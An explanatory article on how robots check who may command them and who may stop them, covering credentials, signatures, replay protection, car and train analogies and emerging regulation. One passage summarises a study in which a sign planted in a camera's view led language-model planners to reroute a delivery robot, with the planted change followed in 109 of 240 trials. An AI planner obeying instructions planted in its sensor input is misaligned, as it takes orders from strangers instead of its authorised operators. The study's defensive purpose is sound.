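# Who may command a robot, and who may stop it: authentication, authorisation and the emergency stop

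## What authentication and authorisation mean for a robot

Most robots now receive their commands from a distance, through an app, a tablet, a fleet server or a microphone. Authentication means checking which person or device is sending a command. Authorisation means deciding whether that sender may give that command to that robot at that time. An office door with a badge reader does both when it identifies a badge and then looks up whether the holder may enter that room on a Sunday. A robot's operators are the people with the right to direct its work, while bystanders are people who happen to be near it and don't have that right.

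Builders of industrial robots could long rely on control of who entered the factory instead of building in authentication and authorisation. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* that the traditional factory robot needed no connection to the outside world, so its designers focused on reliability and accident prevention and gave little thought to intruders. Newer machines take work orders from production software and fetch commands and updates from cloud servers, typically without the firewalls and encrypted links that office computers have had for decades.

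### One command, from person to motor

Suppose a clerk in a hospital pharmacy loads a package onto a delivery robot and says "carry this to room 101". There are at least five points where a check could take place before the robot moves.

The first thing to authenticate is the clerk who gives the command. A spoken command doesn't prove who gave it, so the clerk also needs some proof of identity, such as a PIN or a badge. The second is the device the clerk uses, such as a tablet. The robot receives only the tablet's messages, which are the same whether they come from the clerk or from a visitor who finds the tablet unlocked on the counter. The robot can keep a list of tablets it accepts, which blocks strangers' devices but doesn't stop a stranger from using an accepted one.

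The message travels over a command channel, here the hospital's wireless network and perhaps the robot maker's server. Someone with access to the channel could send a message that appears to come from the tablet (spoofing), or record a genuine message and resend it later (replay). Codes attached to each message can guard against both.

On many newer robots, the message next reaches a planner, an AI model that turns the instruction and the robot's sensor data into a sequence of actions. The command can change at this stage even if nobody has tampered with the channel. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a robot that is taking a package to Room 101 when it passes a sign announcing a new destination, Room 103. The camera captures the sign, the planner treats the words as an update, and the robot delivers the package to the wrong room without colliding with anything. In 240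 trials with two language models as planners, the models followed a planted change to the mission 109 times.

Chepuri and Srivastava allow the planner only to propose actions. The operator signs a structured mission that lists the permitted robot, actions, objects, places and hours, and a separate program with no AI model in it checks every proposed action against that list. In a small test without a physical robot, the program rejected all 109 unauthorised actions.

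The motor controller comes last, turning "forward at half a metre per second" into current in the motors. A check here can catch commands that earlier checks missed. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) applies the idea to excavators. Its permission covers one exact motion, and the system checks it again periodically while the motion runs. Without a check like this, the inside of the robot is an easy way in. Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)*, note that the ports inside a robot's body, which connect sensors, power and other parts, typically have no protection. Because a person who opens an unlocked panel may bypass the tablet, the network and the planner all at once, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues want links inside the robot to meet the same standard as links to the outside.

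### A genuine sender without the right

In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his DJI Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner, with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted a security token that, according to Fortune (2026), proved he owned that specific device. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026), the servers also accepted the token for nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries and gave him their live camera pictures, microphone sound and maps. According to a social media post reproduced in the article, he had access to more than 10,000 vacuums and could also control their movements.

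Authentication worked here, because the token was real and belonged to a real customer. Authorisation failed, because the servers did not check which vacuum was his and refuse him access to the others. A longer password or a fingerprint reader would not have helped. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* calls the fault a "backend validation issue" and reports that the company found no evidence of misuse of user data. Two updates in February fixed the fault.

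Authorisation can check finer details than ownership. In a hospital example from Chepuri and Srivastava, the order covers one medicine package, one nurse station and a deadline of 14:30. It allows the robot to use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors, but not to enter private offices or record video. Anything beyond those terms needs a new order from somebody with the right to give it.

### Who has a claim on the robot

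The owner decides who else gets access, but may not know how to operate the robot. In a home, the owner and the operator are usually the same person, but in a hospital, an institution owns the robot and trained staff operate it. Two operators can also interfere with each other. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey with a checklist for AI-driven factory robots, calls for a guarantee that only one authorised person is in control at any time, even in noisy or disrupted conditions.

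A maintenance technician needs powers that an operator should not have, such as changing the software or moving an arm with the guard open, and needs them while standing within the robot's reach. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) lists as a classic hazard a worker being trapped between a robot and a wall or another machine during programming or maintenance. An authenticated start command from the regular operator could kill the technician during this work. Authorisation therefore has to depend on what the robot is doing as well as on who gives the command.

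The maker's staff may connect to the robot remotely to install updates or diagnose faults, and sometimes to do part of its work. The home humanoid sold by 1X, for example, often relies on some human help, according to Popular Science. Remote staff see only what the robot's sensors show them. Firefighters and police, by contrast, are at the scene but may urgently need to move or disable a robot on which they have no account.

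The remaining role is the bystander, such as a patient in the corridor, who should not direct deliveries but may need to stop the robot if it runs over their foot. Lawmakers are still adding roles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the older machinery directive, adds definitions of "supervisor" and "autonomous mobile machinery", according to a list of changes from the European standards body CEN.

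### Kinds of credential

A credential is whatever a person or device presents to prove identity. Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) contain the current rules on logging in. The rules concern people using online services, so a robot designer has to adapt them.

NIST's *Glossary* lists three kinds of proof: something you know, something you have and something you are. Passwords and PINs are things you know. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* counts printed code cards, phones and one-time code generators as things you have. The third kind includes your face, fingerprint and voice. Each kind can fail around a robot, because a colleague can overhear a PIN or borrow a badge, and someone can easily record a voice, which the speaker cannot replace.

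Combining proofs of identity helps only if they are of different kinds. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* explains that a PIN plus a password is still one factor, because both are things the user knows. NIST also does not accept a bodily feature as the only proof, but allows it together with a physical device. A home robot that obeys any voice resembling its owner's would not meet that standard.

### Keys, challenges, signatures and certificates

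A badge or tablet normally holds a secret number, called a key. In the simplest arrangement, the robot holds the same key. Sending the key over the air would reveal it to anyone listening, so engineers use a method called challenge and response. The robot sends a new random number. The tablet combines that number with the key in a calculation that is impractical to reverse, and sends back the result. The robot does the same calculation and checks that the results match. An eavesdropper who records the exchange can't reuse the tablet's reply as long as the robot never sends the same random number again.

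With a shared key, any robot that can check the tablet's messages could also impersonate the tablet. If a whole fleet uses one key, a thief who takes apart a single robot may get the key to all of them. Key pairs avoid this. The tablet keeps a private key *sk* secret and gives out a matching public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, it computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The robot runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns 1 if the signature fits the message and 0 if it does not, for example because someone changed "101" to "103" on the way. The robot needs no secret to do this, so stealing the robot does not let anyone forge the tablet's orders.

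A public key is only a number, so the robot needs evidence that the key belongs to the pharmacy's tablet. That evidence is a certificate, a short document that gives the tablet's name and public key and is signed by an authority whose own public key the robot already holds. The hospital can then add another tablet by issuing one more certificate, without visiting every robot.

NIST notes that a digital signature on its own does not hide a message or protect against replay. Chepuri and Srivastava stress that a valid signature also does not show that a mission is safe or correctly written. If the clerk signs an order for the wrong room, the signature is still valid and the robot goes to the wrong room.

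### An hour after the login

Entering a PIN for every joystick movement would be impractical, so after a successful login the system opens a session, and the device presents a temporary session secret in place of the PIN or badge. The secret shows that commands are still coming from the same device, or from someone who has stolen a copy of the secret. It shows very little about who is using the device, because the clerk may have gone to lunch or handed the tablet to a trainee.

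NIST's *Session Management* requires services to repeat authentication periodically to confirm that the user "has not walked away without logging out". One time limit runs from the last authentication and another from the last activity. Services also may not treat an access token, the pass that lets an application act for a user, as evidence that the user is present, since it can stay valid long after the user has left. But NIST warns that people who are constantly asked for credentials find workarounds, such as having the device remember the PIN, and then the check no longer confirms that the user is there.

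A system can also check an operator's identity by how they move. In *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020) considered remote surgery, where an attacker might take over the link after the surgeon has logged in and where encryption and signature checks can add delay. They asked ten people to move a virtual ring between pegs with a force-feedback controller, five times each, and recorded speed, orientation and force sixty times a second. They built a statistical model of each person's gestures from the recordings, then tested it on new movement in windows as short as one second. The method classified 70% of the movement correctly, and 81% on a separate set of recordings from a surgical robot.

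That is impressive for one second of hand movement, but it is far from good enough to decide alone whether a robot keeps working, because a robot that froze at every mismatch would keep stopping throughout the day. The signal looks more useful as a prompt for a new login or a reason to slow down.

### Security and safety

Security means protection from hostile people, and safety means protection from accidents. Engineers in both fields use the word "risk", but they assess it differently. In the usual formulas, as given by Gleirscher and colleagues, safety risk is the likelihood of a hazard times its severity. Security risk starts from the threat and the access an attacker could get, and it covers losses of trade secrets and reputation as well as harm to people. Because attackers choose when to act, a failure rate from past accidents is of little use in predicting the next attack.

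Poor security can let an attacker disable a robot's safety systems. Zhu and colleagues describe an attack on a mobile transport robot for factories, of a type that can carry up to 250 kilograms. Its laser scanners detect obstacles, and a dedicated safety computer cuts power to the motors when something comes too close. Both the robot's own Wi-Fi network and the safety computer still had their default passwords. An attacker could join the network, download the safety program, change it to ignore the scanners and load it back. The robot would then keep driving even when it detected a person in its path. An attacker could also disable the emergency stop the same way. The manufacturer has since fixed the flaw.

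Whether a robot's action is safe is a separate question from whether it is authorised. Chepuri and Srivastava write *S*(*s*, *a*) = 1 when action *a* is safe in state *s*, which covers the robot and its surroundings, and define Π<sub>M</sub>(*s*, *t*) as the set of actions that mission *M* authorises in that state at time *t*. The detour to Room 103 is safe but not authorised. If a patient is lying across the corridor, driving to Room 101 is unsafe even though the mission authorises it. Their design lets the robot act only if the action passes both tests.

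### In doubt, stay still

A robot should refuse a command to move if it cannot establish who gave it, but it should usually obey a command to stop even then.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an injury does harm *H*, which is a thousand times the harm *D* done by a needless delay. Suppose also that a start command comes from a genuine operator with probability *p* and, as a worst case, that obeying an impostor always leads to an injury. Refusing the command then does *pD* of harm on average and obeying it does (1 − *p*)*H*, so obeying makes sense only if *p* is above *H*/(*H* + *D*), or about 99.9%. For a stop command, let *q* be the probability that there is real danger and that stopping would prevent the injury. Ignoring the command does *qH* of harm on average and obeying it does (1 − *q*)*D*, so stopping makes sense if *q* is above *D*/(*H* + *D*), or about 0.1%. The figures are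 invented, but the two thresholds stay far apart whenever an injury does far more harm than a delay.

The sender's identity matters little for a stop command compared with whether there is danger, and a patient with a foot under the wheel knows more about that than an operator at a desk. The checklist in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* includes a requirement that operators and users be able to halt the robot instantly through every interface. Bystanders should be able to halt it too, since they may also be the ones who see the danger.

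"Usually" is needed because standing still is not always a safe state, meaning a condition in which the machine harms nobody. A legged robot that loses power can fall on someone, and a driverless car can stop on a level crossing. This is one reason standards distinguish between cutting the power and braking under control. Delays also do more harm when somebody causes them on purpose. Chepuri and Srivastava describe an attack in which a stream of false warnings keeps a robot stationary. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine, *D* may not be much smaller than *H*.

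Once the robot has stopped, the strict rule applies again. Releasing the stop (the reset) is separate from ordering the robot to move (the restart). The restart requires the same authorisation as any other start command, so the patient who stopped the robot does not gain the right to restart it.

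## How cars and trains control who may drive

Makers of cars and trains had to decide who may set a heavy machine in motion long before robot makers did. A car starts for anyone who has its key, including a child or a thief. A licensed train driver who has the key must still wait at a red signal, however experienced they are. A robot may need some of the checks used for each.

### From the metal key to the phone

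The oldest credential for a car is a metal key cut to fit one lock. The lock responds only to the key's shape, so a copy works as well as the original. A thief can also bypass the lock by hot-wiring the car, which means joining the wires the key would normally connect.

The immobiliser, an electronic device that keeps the engine off unless the right key is present, makes hot-wiring much harder. The key's plastic head contains a chip with a secret number. When the driver turns the key, the car checks the chip by radio, using challenge and response. If the reply is wrong, the car's computer leaves parts such as the fuel pump and the starter disabled, so joining the wires at the switch doesn't start the engine. By one estimate, fitting immobilisers to all cars cut car theft by 40%. However, an attacker can find a secret that is too short by trying every value. Researchers showed this in 2005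 with a widely used early chip, whose 40-bit secret had about 1.1 trillion possible values.

The car also needs a list of keys it accepts, and a way for someone to add to it. The first version of Ford's immobiliser let anyone with one working key program another. The second version required two working keys, so a person who borrowed one could drive the car but couldn't make a permanent copy. A valet key also limits what a borrower can do, without the car having to identify the person using it. It starts the engine and opens the driver's door but not the boot or the glove compartment, and on some fast cars it also limits the engine's power.

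Remote controls then removed the need to put a key in the door. Early ones sent the same code at every press, so a thief could record and replay it. Newer ones change the code each time. With keyless entry, the driver touches the door handle without pressing a button, the car sends a challenge, and the key fob in the driver's pocket replies. Phone keys work in much the same way, and the owner can send a key to a relative's phone and cancel it later.

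### The right key in the wrong place

Keyless entry relies on the car's radio challenge being so weak that only a nearby fob can receive it and reply. Two thieves with a pair of radio devices can defeat this, one standing by the car and the other outside the house where the fob is kept. Their devices relay the car's challenge to the fob and the fob's reply to the car, which unlocks and starts.

The attack works because the car checks which fob is replying but not how far away it is. A longer secret or a better cipher wouldn't stop the thieves, because they never learn the secret. Changing the code each time doesn't help either, because the real fob produces each new reply.

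The answer is to measure the distance by timing the reply. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, *c*, which is about 30 centimetres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). If the car receives the reply a time *T* after sending its challenge, and the fob takes a known time τ to calculate it, the distance is

*d* = *c*(*T* − τ)/2.

A signal takes at least 133 nanoseconds to travel to a fob 20 metres away and back. A relay can make the signal stronger but can't make it arrive sooner. A car that accepts only fobs within two metres allows about 13 nanoseconds of travel, so it would refuse this one.

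A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres, so many newer fobs and phones use ultra-wideband radio, whose very short pulses can be timed precisely enough. The pulses must also follow a pattern that outsiders can't predict, or a thief could send them early and make the fob seem closer than it is.

Even a perfect measurement of the fob's distance shows only that it is beside the car, so a thief carrying a stolen fob would pass the test.

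### Control through the maker's website

Many cars now also accept commands from the maker's servers. In November 2024 the security researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah took over a Subaru employee's account on a staff website for managing connected cars. As Curry recounts in *Hacking Subaru*, the account gave them access to cars across the United States, Canada and Japan. Knowing only a stranger's licence plate, they could have located the car, unlocked it, or started and stopped it remotely.

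They tested this on a friend's car with her permission. They looked up her licence plate, added themselves as authorised users and sent the unlock command, and the car unlocked. She received no message about the new users or the unlocking. The website also held a year of location history for each car, accurate to five metres. The history for the car Curry had bought his mother contained about 1,600 points. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of his report, and he says nobody exploited it maliciously.

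Curry had first tried the app that Subaru's customers use and found it well secured. The weak point was the staff website, which gave employees access to every car because their work required it. The DJI vacuums had a different flaw, in that the servers failed to restrict customers to their own machines. Repairing Subaru's login kept strangers out but did not reduce what an employee could do. Curry notes that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car owner in California without setting off any alarm, because such searches are part of the job.

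A robot maker with a similar website could require the owner's approval before staff connect, or at least notify the owner when someone gains access. These safeguards are arguably more necessary for robots than for cars, because a start command could set a robot walking, whereas remote start normally just runs a parked car's engine and the driver still needs the key to drive away.

### Having a key and having a licence

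A driving licence is evidence that its holder once passed a test. Police officers, rental companies and employers check it, usually long before or after the engine starts, but the car doesn't. A teenager who takes a parent's keys can therefore start the car without a licence, because the key is a valid credential. Someone who steals a car may be a licensed, competent driver but doesn't have the owner's permission.

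A licence also covers only certain kinds of vehicle, so someone licensed to drive a small car may not be allowed to drive a forty-tonne lorry. It shows little about the driver's condition on a given evening. Cars rarely check the driver's fitness directly, but some drivers with drink-driving convictions must use an alcohol interlock, which requires a breath sample before the engine will start.

Society relies on the threat of punishment to control most drivers. This works fairly well because cars have number plates, police patrol the roads, and the person responsible for the driving is normally behind the wheel.

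### What a train driver needs before moving

A train driver switches on the controls with a cab key. The key is weak proof of identity, since keys of the same pattern often fit many trains. It is more useful for settling which cab is in command. Most passenger trains have a cab at each end, and switching on one cab normally locks the driving controls in the other.

The driver may then have to enter an identification number. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a signalling system that many countries are installing, the driver enters one at the start of a journey, along with details of the train such as its length and braking ability. The number's main use is to show afterwards who was driving, and it isn't secret like a PIN.

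Checks on competence come earlier, when the employer assigns drivers to trains. European Union law requires a driver to have a licence, which shows general knowledge and medical fitness, and a certificate from the employer, which lists the types of train and the lines the driver may work on. A driver with years of experience on one line may still need training before driving the same train on another, because the gradients, signals and speed limits are different.

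Once the train is moving, another device checks that the driver is still there. The simplest kind is a dead-man's pedal or handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. A serious weakness of the pedal became clear in January 2003, when a driver had a heart attack at the controls near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The weight of his legs apparently kept the pedal in position, and the train left the track on a curve, killing him and six passengers.

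A vigilance device is harder to satisfy by accident. It sounds an alert at intervals, often about once a minute, and brakes the train if the driver doesn't respond within a few seconds. A driver can still respond out of habit without paying attention, and the device would accept a response from anyone in the cab.

### Permission to enter the next stretch of track

Before setting off, a train driver also needs a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a certain point. On many lines, a signaller gives this permission by setting a signal to green. Equipment called an interlocking prevents the signaller from giving two trains conflicting permissions.

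On some single-track lines, permission to enter a section is a physical object called a token. A driver may not enter without it, and the system releases only one at a time. Holding the token shows that no other train has permission to be in that section, but it shows nothing about the driver's identity or skill.

Train drivers need permission in advance because trains take so long to stop. A train travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 200 kilometres an hour, slowing at 0.7 metres per second squared, that is about 2.2 kilometres, much farther than a driver can reliably see. The signaller's equipment detects what is on the track beyond the driver's view.

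ETCS also enforces the permission. The onboard computer calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop before the point where its authority ends. With 500 metres left and the same braking, that is about 95 kilometres an hour, before safety margins. If the driver goes too fast, the computer applies the brakes.

A train can stop without a movement authority. The driver can brake at any time, passengers have an emergency brake, and some railways let a radio signal halt every train in range, which makes false stops possible.

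### When there is no driver

On a fully driverless line such as the Copenhagen Metro, computers accelerate and brake the trains and open the doors. The signalling system sends movement authorities directly to the trains, and staff in a control room set the service and deal with faults. If the automation fails, a trained employee can board the train, unlock a covered control panel and drive by hand.

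The driver's job of watching the track is harder to automate. Driverless train lines depend on keeping the public away from moving trains, using fences, platform doors and sensors that detect people on the track. Driverless taxis and most mobile robots work without that protection.

The checks on cars and trains answer four separate questions:

| Question | Car | Train with a driver | Driverless train |
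|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the credential? | Whoever has the key or phone | Whoever has the cab key | Control-room staff with a login |
| Who is competent? | A licence, which the car doesn't check | A licence, plus a certificate for the train type and line | Training of control-room staff and testing of the software |
| Who is present? | Whoever is in the driver's seat | Dead-man's or vigilance device | Staff on duty in the control room |
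| Is this movement allowed here and now? | Traffic rules and the driver's judgement | Movement authority from the signaller | Movement authority sent to the train |

Passing one check doesn't make up for failing another. At Waterfall, the driver had the right key and training and was in his seat, but he was no longer able to drive. A thief with a stolen fob passes the check for a key even if they have never driven.

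### Where robots differ

A driver's seat holds one person within reach of the controls. It also exposes the driver to some of the danger, which is a reason to drive carefully. Most mobile robots have no seat. A permit law from the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2017) defines a pavement delivery robot as a device that works "without a human operator sitting or standing upon" it and physically controlling it. The person in charge may be holding a joystick ten metres away or sitting in an office in another country, and bystanders often can't tell who it is.

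Several people may also give orders to the same robot. In a home, two parents with valid credentials can send the robot to different rooms within the same minute. The railway rule that only one cab is active at a time would suit direct driving with a joystick, as long as handing over control is a deliberate act. It suits errands less well, because several nurses may have good reasons to give one hospital robot jobs during the same morning.

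A distance check is useless for remote operators, who are meant to be far from the robot. KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a San Francisco company, Tau Robotics, that hires out humanoid cleaners while people supervise them remotely. A vigilance device could work for these supervisors, but if one employee supervises several robots, pressing a button shows only that the employee is awake, not which robot they are watching.

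The connection can also fail. A train can brake when the driver stops responding, but a humanoid halfway up a staircase may need to reach a stable position before it stops. A new California law requires stronger remote operator support for driverless taxis from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

Bystanders are the biggest problem with comparing robots to railways. A signaller can reserve a section of track because fences keep most people out and equipment detects the trains. Fleet management software can likewise reserve a corridor or a lift for one robot, which keeps robots from blocking each other. But patients and visitors use the same spaces without reserving them, so a robot with a reservation still has to check continuously that nobody is in the way.

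Low speed makes this easier. A fast train needs permission that covers kilometres, but a robot moving at one metre per second and slowing at one metre per second squared stops in half a metre. Its permission can therefore cover the next metre or two and expire unless the system renews it. The excavator system that rechecks its permission during each motion already works somewhat like this.

### Should robot operators need a licence?

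At a lantern festival in Taishan, southern China, a humanoid robot made by Unitree approached the spectator barrier and lurched towards an elderly woman, almost hitting her with its head. Viewers of the video disagreed about whether the robot had attacked her or tripped. In a 2025 ScienceAlert article about the incident, Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska, robotics researchers at Edinburgh Napier University, pointed out that people often control such machines remotely and argued that governments had given very little thought to the risks.

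They note that drones are subject to aviation law, but that no specific laws covered walking robots. Nothing in the UK prevented an owner from taking a robot dog through a busy park or a humanoid to the pub. As a first step, they suggest banning people from controlling a robot while drunk, on drugs or distracted by a phone. They would also consider restricting robots in crowded confined spaces, near fire or chemical hazards, and on roofs.

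Strathearn and Sobolewska also want robot companies to train operators, and want systems that alert operators when their attention lapses, like those installed in lorries in London in 2024. In railway terms, they ask for a vigilance device, some limits on where a robot may go, and training for the person in charge. They do not propose a licence, but an independent test would be more reliable than one run by a company that wants to sell robots, because the company has little reason to fail its own customers.

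The main objection to licensing is that it would burden machines that pose little danger. San Francisco's 2017 law on delivery robots shows how this can happen. According to AgriTechTomorrow's *San Francisco to robots* (2017), the law allowed three robots per company and nine across the city, required a human monitor, and set a top speed of three miles an hour. It also confined the robots to industrial areas where almost nobody lived, which made it hard to test deliveries to customers. Supporters wanted to protect children, older people and disabled people on crowded pavements, and the law was milder than the complete ban first proposed.

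Some arithmetic supports the objection, at least for small wheeled robots. A 50-kilogram robot moving at three miles an hour has about 45 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,500-kilogram car at thirty miles an hour has about 135,000 joules, or 3,000 times as much. But a slow robot can be dangerous in other ways. A humanoid of the same weight, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, releases about 440 joules if it falls over, roughly ten times the energy of the rolling robot. Its arms may also be strong enough to injure someone while it stands still.

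Licensing robot operators according to the danger involved would make more sense than applying one rule to every robot. Britain regulates drones this way. The person responsible for a drone registers, the person who flies it passes an online theory test, and the lightest drones are exempt. A similar scheme could exempt robot vacuums and require a test for anyone who takes a full-size humanoid into a crowd.

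Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED in August 2026 that it wasn't a bad idea to start thinking about legislation, but that robots able to do practical tasks were at least ten years away. That is a reason not to hurry, but a clumsy robot can hurt people too. The robot in Taishan wasn't doing a practical task when it lunged.

### Permits and identity codes

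Recent rules mostly cover companies and machines. In August 2026 the supervisors of San Mateo County, California, approved a resolution on commercial humanoids. Its requirements include permits, emergency kill switches and fire safety, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). The next month the supervisors voted 4–0 to advance a permit system. It applies only in unincorporated areas (those outside the county's cities), according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026).

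TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) explains that the proposed permit covers robots that run on lithium-ion batteries, use cameras or sensors, and work with some autonomy in places open to workers or the public. Final adoption was still pending in mid-September. The definition could cover a slow floor cleaner as well as a humanoid, and critics of licensing object to that breadth. The permit would go to the business, and the published terms deal more with battery fires and lost jobs than with the skill of the person directing the robot. San José Spotlight's *San Jose to develop regulations for delivery robots* reports that officials in nearby San José planned similar permits for companies with delivery robots, to be renewed each year.

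China has gone further in registering the robots themselves. A Chinese standard gives every humanoid a permanent 29-character identity code, according to Zhou (2026) in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, a report for the news agency Xinhua. Sellers must register each robot in a product information system before people in China use it. A repair company needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must link the new part to the robot's code and retest the robot. By June 2026 more than 28,000 robots had codes. A separate draft standard on the ethics of humanoids would require tamper-proof IDs, according to Stan (2026) in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*.

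From 29 December 2026, China will also require licences to export advanced legged robots, according to *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools* (Stan, 2026). That rule controls who may send a robot abroad, not who may operate one. In the UK, Strathearn was still warning in 2026 that no specific rules covered humanoids in public spaces or around children (Scottish Business News, 2026).

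Registration helps after an accident. Xie Shaofeng, who heads the committee behind the Chinese standard, told Zhou that without reliable data it is hard to tell whether the user made a mistake or the product was defective. But an identity code, like a number plate, identifies only the machine, so finding out who was controlling the robot takes a separate record of the operator's login and commands.

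## Checking that a command comes from the operator

A record of logins and commands can show who was in control only if the robot can tell the operator's commands from everyone else's. Most robots can't recognise the operator directly, so they check the controller that sends the command, such as a tablet or a joystick. The robot first has to establish which controller to accept commands from, and then check that every message comes from it.

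### Pairing a robot with a controller

Pairing is the setup step in which a robot and a controller agree on a secret key, which they later use to recognise each other. A new robot can't tell its buyer's phone from a neighbour's, because both reach it by the same radio. It needs evidence from outside the radio link, usually that the person has physical access to the robot. The owner might plug in a cable or scan a code printed under the battery cover.

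Some devices have a button that allows pairing for a minute or two. Pressing it shows that someone is standing at the robot, but any phone in range could pair during that time. A printed code gives better protection if every robot has a different one and visitors can't see it.

The two devices also have to agree on the key without sending it over the air. The standard method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, starts from two public numbers, *g* and a very large prime *p*. The tablet picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup> mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*<sup>*a*</sup> by *p*. The robot picks a secret *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup> mod *p*. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get *g*<sup>*ab*</sup> mod *p*, which becomes the key. An eavesdropper can read both messages but can't feasibly work out the key from them.

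Agreeing on a key doesn't verify the identity of either device. An attacker in the middle could agree on one key with the tablet and another with the robot, then read and alter everything that passes between them. Bluetooth has a pairing mode that guards against this. Both devices calculate a six-digit number from the exchange and display it, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. With an attacker in the middle, they would match only about once in a million attempts. A robot without a screen could read its number aloud.

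Pairing by hand is impractical for a large fleet, but certificates can replace it. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a system for uncrewed military vehicles in which an offline authority signs a certificate for every vehicle and control station. When a station connects to a vehicle, the two check each other's certificates and then agree on a new key for that session.

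An owner who sells a robot or loses a tablet should also be able to undo the pairing by deleting the old key. A borrower shouldn't be able to pair a phone and keep control after returning the robot. Ford's rule that programming a new car key requires two existing ones would work for robots too, with a reset button inside the robot for an owner who has lost every controller.

### The rule for each message

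Once the robot and the controller share a key *K*, the controller attaches a message authentication code to everything it sends:

code = MAC<sub>*K*</sub>(robot identity ‖ *n* ‖ *t* ‖ command)

The sign ‖ means that the controller joins the items end to end. The counter *n* goes up by one with each message, and *t* is the time of sending. MAC is a calculation that mixes the key with the message to produce a code. Changing a single digit produces an unrelated code, and nobody can feasibly calculate the right code without the key.

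The robot obeys only if the message passes three checks:

- The code equals the one the robot calculates itself, using its own identity and its own copy of *K*.
- The counter is higher than the counter of the last message it accepted.
- The message is recent, for example less than 400 milliseconds old.

Including the robot's identity keeps a command for one robot from working on another that has the same key. The counter blocks repeated messages. Each new counter must be higher than the last, but not necessarily by one, because radio links lose messages. The robot should store a new counter only after checking the code. Otherwise an attacker could send a forged message with a very high counter, and the robot would then reject the operator's real messages as old.

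The age limit guards against an attacker who jams the robot's receiver while recording the operator's "forward" command. The robot never received that command, so the command's counter is still higher than the last one the robot accepted. If the operator gives up and sends nothing more, the attacker could send the recording ten minutes later and pass the other two checks.

Rebolo and colleagues use a compact version of this rule. Security adds about 25 bytes to each message: one for its type, eight for the time and 16 for the code. A 16-byte code has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values, far too many to guess. Their vehicles discard duplicates and any message outside a 400-millisecond window. This time check requires the clocks on both sides to agree closely, and Rebolo and colleagues list clock tampering among the attacks they expect. A robot without a reliable clock can send the controller a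 new random number several times a second and accept only commands that include a recent one.

### Checksums don't identify the sender

Many robot messages carry a checksum, a number that the receiver uses to detect transmission errors. It looks like a message authentication code, but calculating it requires no secret, so an attacker who changes the command can calculate a new checksum.

The main open-source drone autopilots use a messaging protocol called MAVLink. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), version 1 has no authentication, so anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can inject commands. Version 2 has optional message authentication codes, which use one key shared by all devices in the network. This keeps out anyone without the key, but any device in the network can still impersonate another.

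In *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026), Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues tested what can happen when operators leave the option off, as some do to make setup easier. They simulated a drone and its control station communicating over a 5G network, with an attacker in control of a base station. The attacker hijacked the drone's course by rewriting navigation commands while keeping the checksums valid. The 5G network's encryption didn't prevent this because it protects messages only between the device and the base station, whereas a code that the drone itself checks protects them all the way from the control station to the drone.

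### A recorded "forward" command

Suppose an operator is steering hospital robot 12 with a tablet that sends ten messages a second. At 10:00:00 the tablet sends "forward" with counter 501. The message arrives 20 milliseconds later. The last counter was 500 and the code is right, so the robot moves.

An attacker in the corridor records the message and sends it again five minutes later, when the robot is standing at the top of a staircase and its last counter is 3,501. The code is still right because the message hasn't changed, but the counter is 3,000 too low and the message is 300 seconds old, so the robot rejects it and doesn't move.

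The attacker could try other versions, with these results:

| What the attacker sends | Code | Counter | Age | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recording, unchanged | Right | Too low | 300 seconds | Refused |
| The recording with a new counter and time | Wrong | High enough | Recent | Refused |
| A later "forward" that the attacker jammed and held for ten seconds, while the tablet sent nothing else | Right | High enough | 10 seconds | Refused |
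| The unchanged recording, sent to robot 14 | Wrong | Depends on robot 14 | 300 seconds | Refused |

Encryption alone wouldn't have stopped the replay, because an attacker can resend a recording without being able to read it. The rule also doesn't help if a stranger picks up the operator's unlocked tablet.

### The heartbeat and the lost link

A robot that followed its last command until a new one arrived would keep driving with nobody in control if the connection dropped after "forward". To prevent this, the controller sends a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals that shows the link still works. If no valid heartbeat arrives within a set time, the robot goes to a safe state.

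The time limit determines how far the robot can travel after losing contact. At speed *v*, with time limit *T* and braking *a*, that distance is

*d* = *vT* + *v*²/(2*a*).

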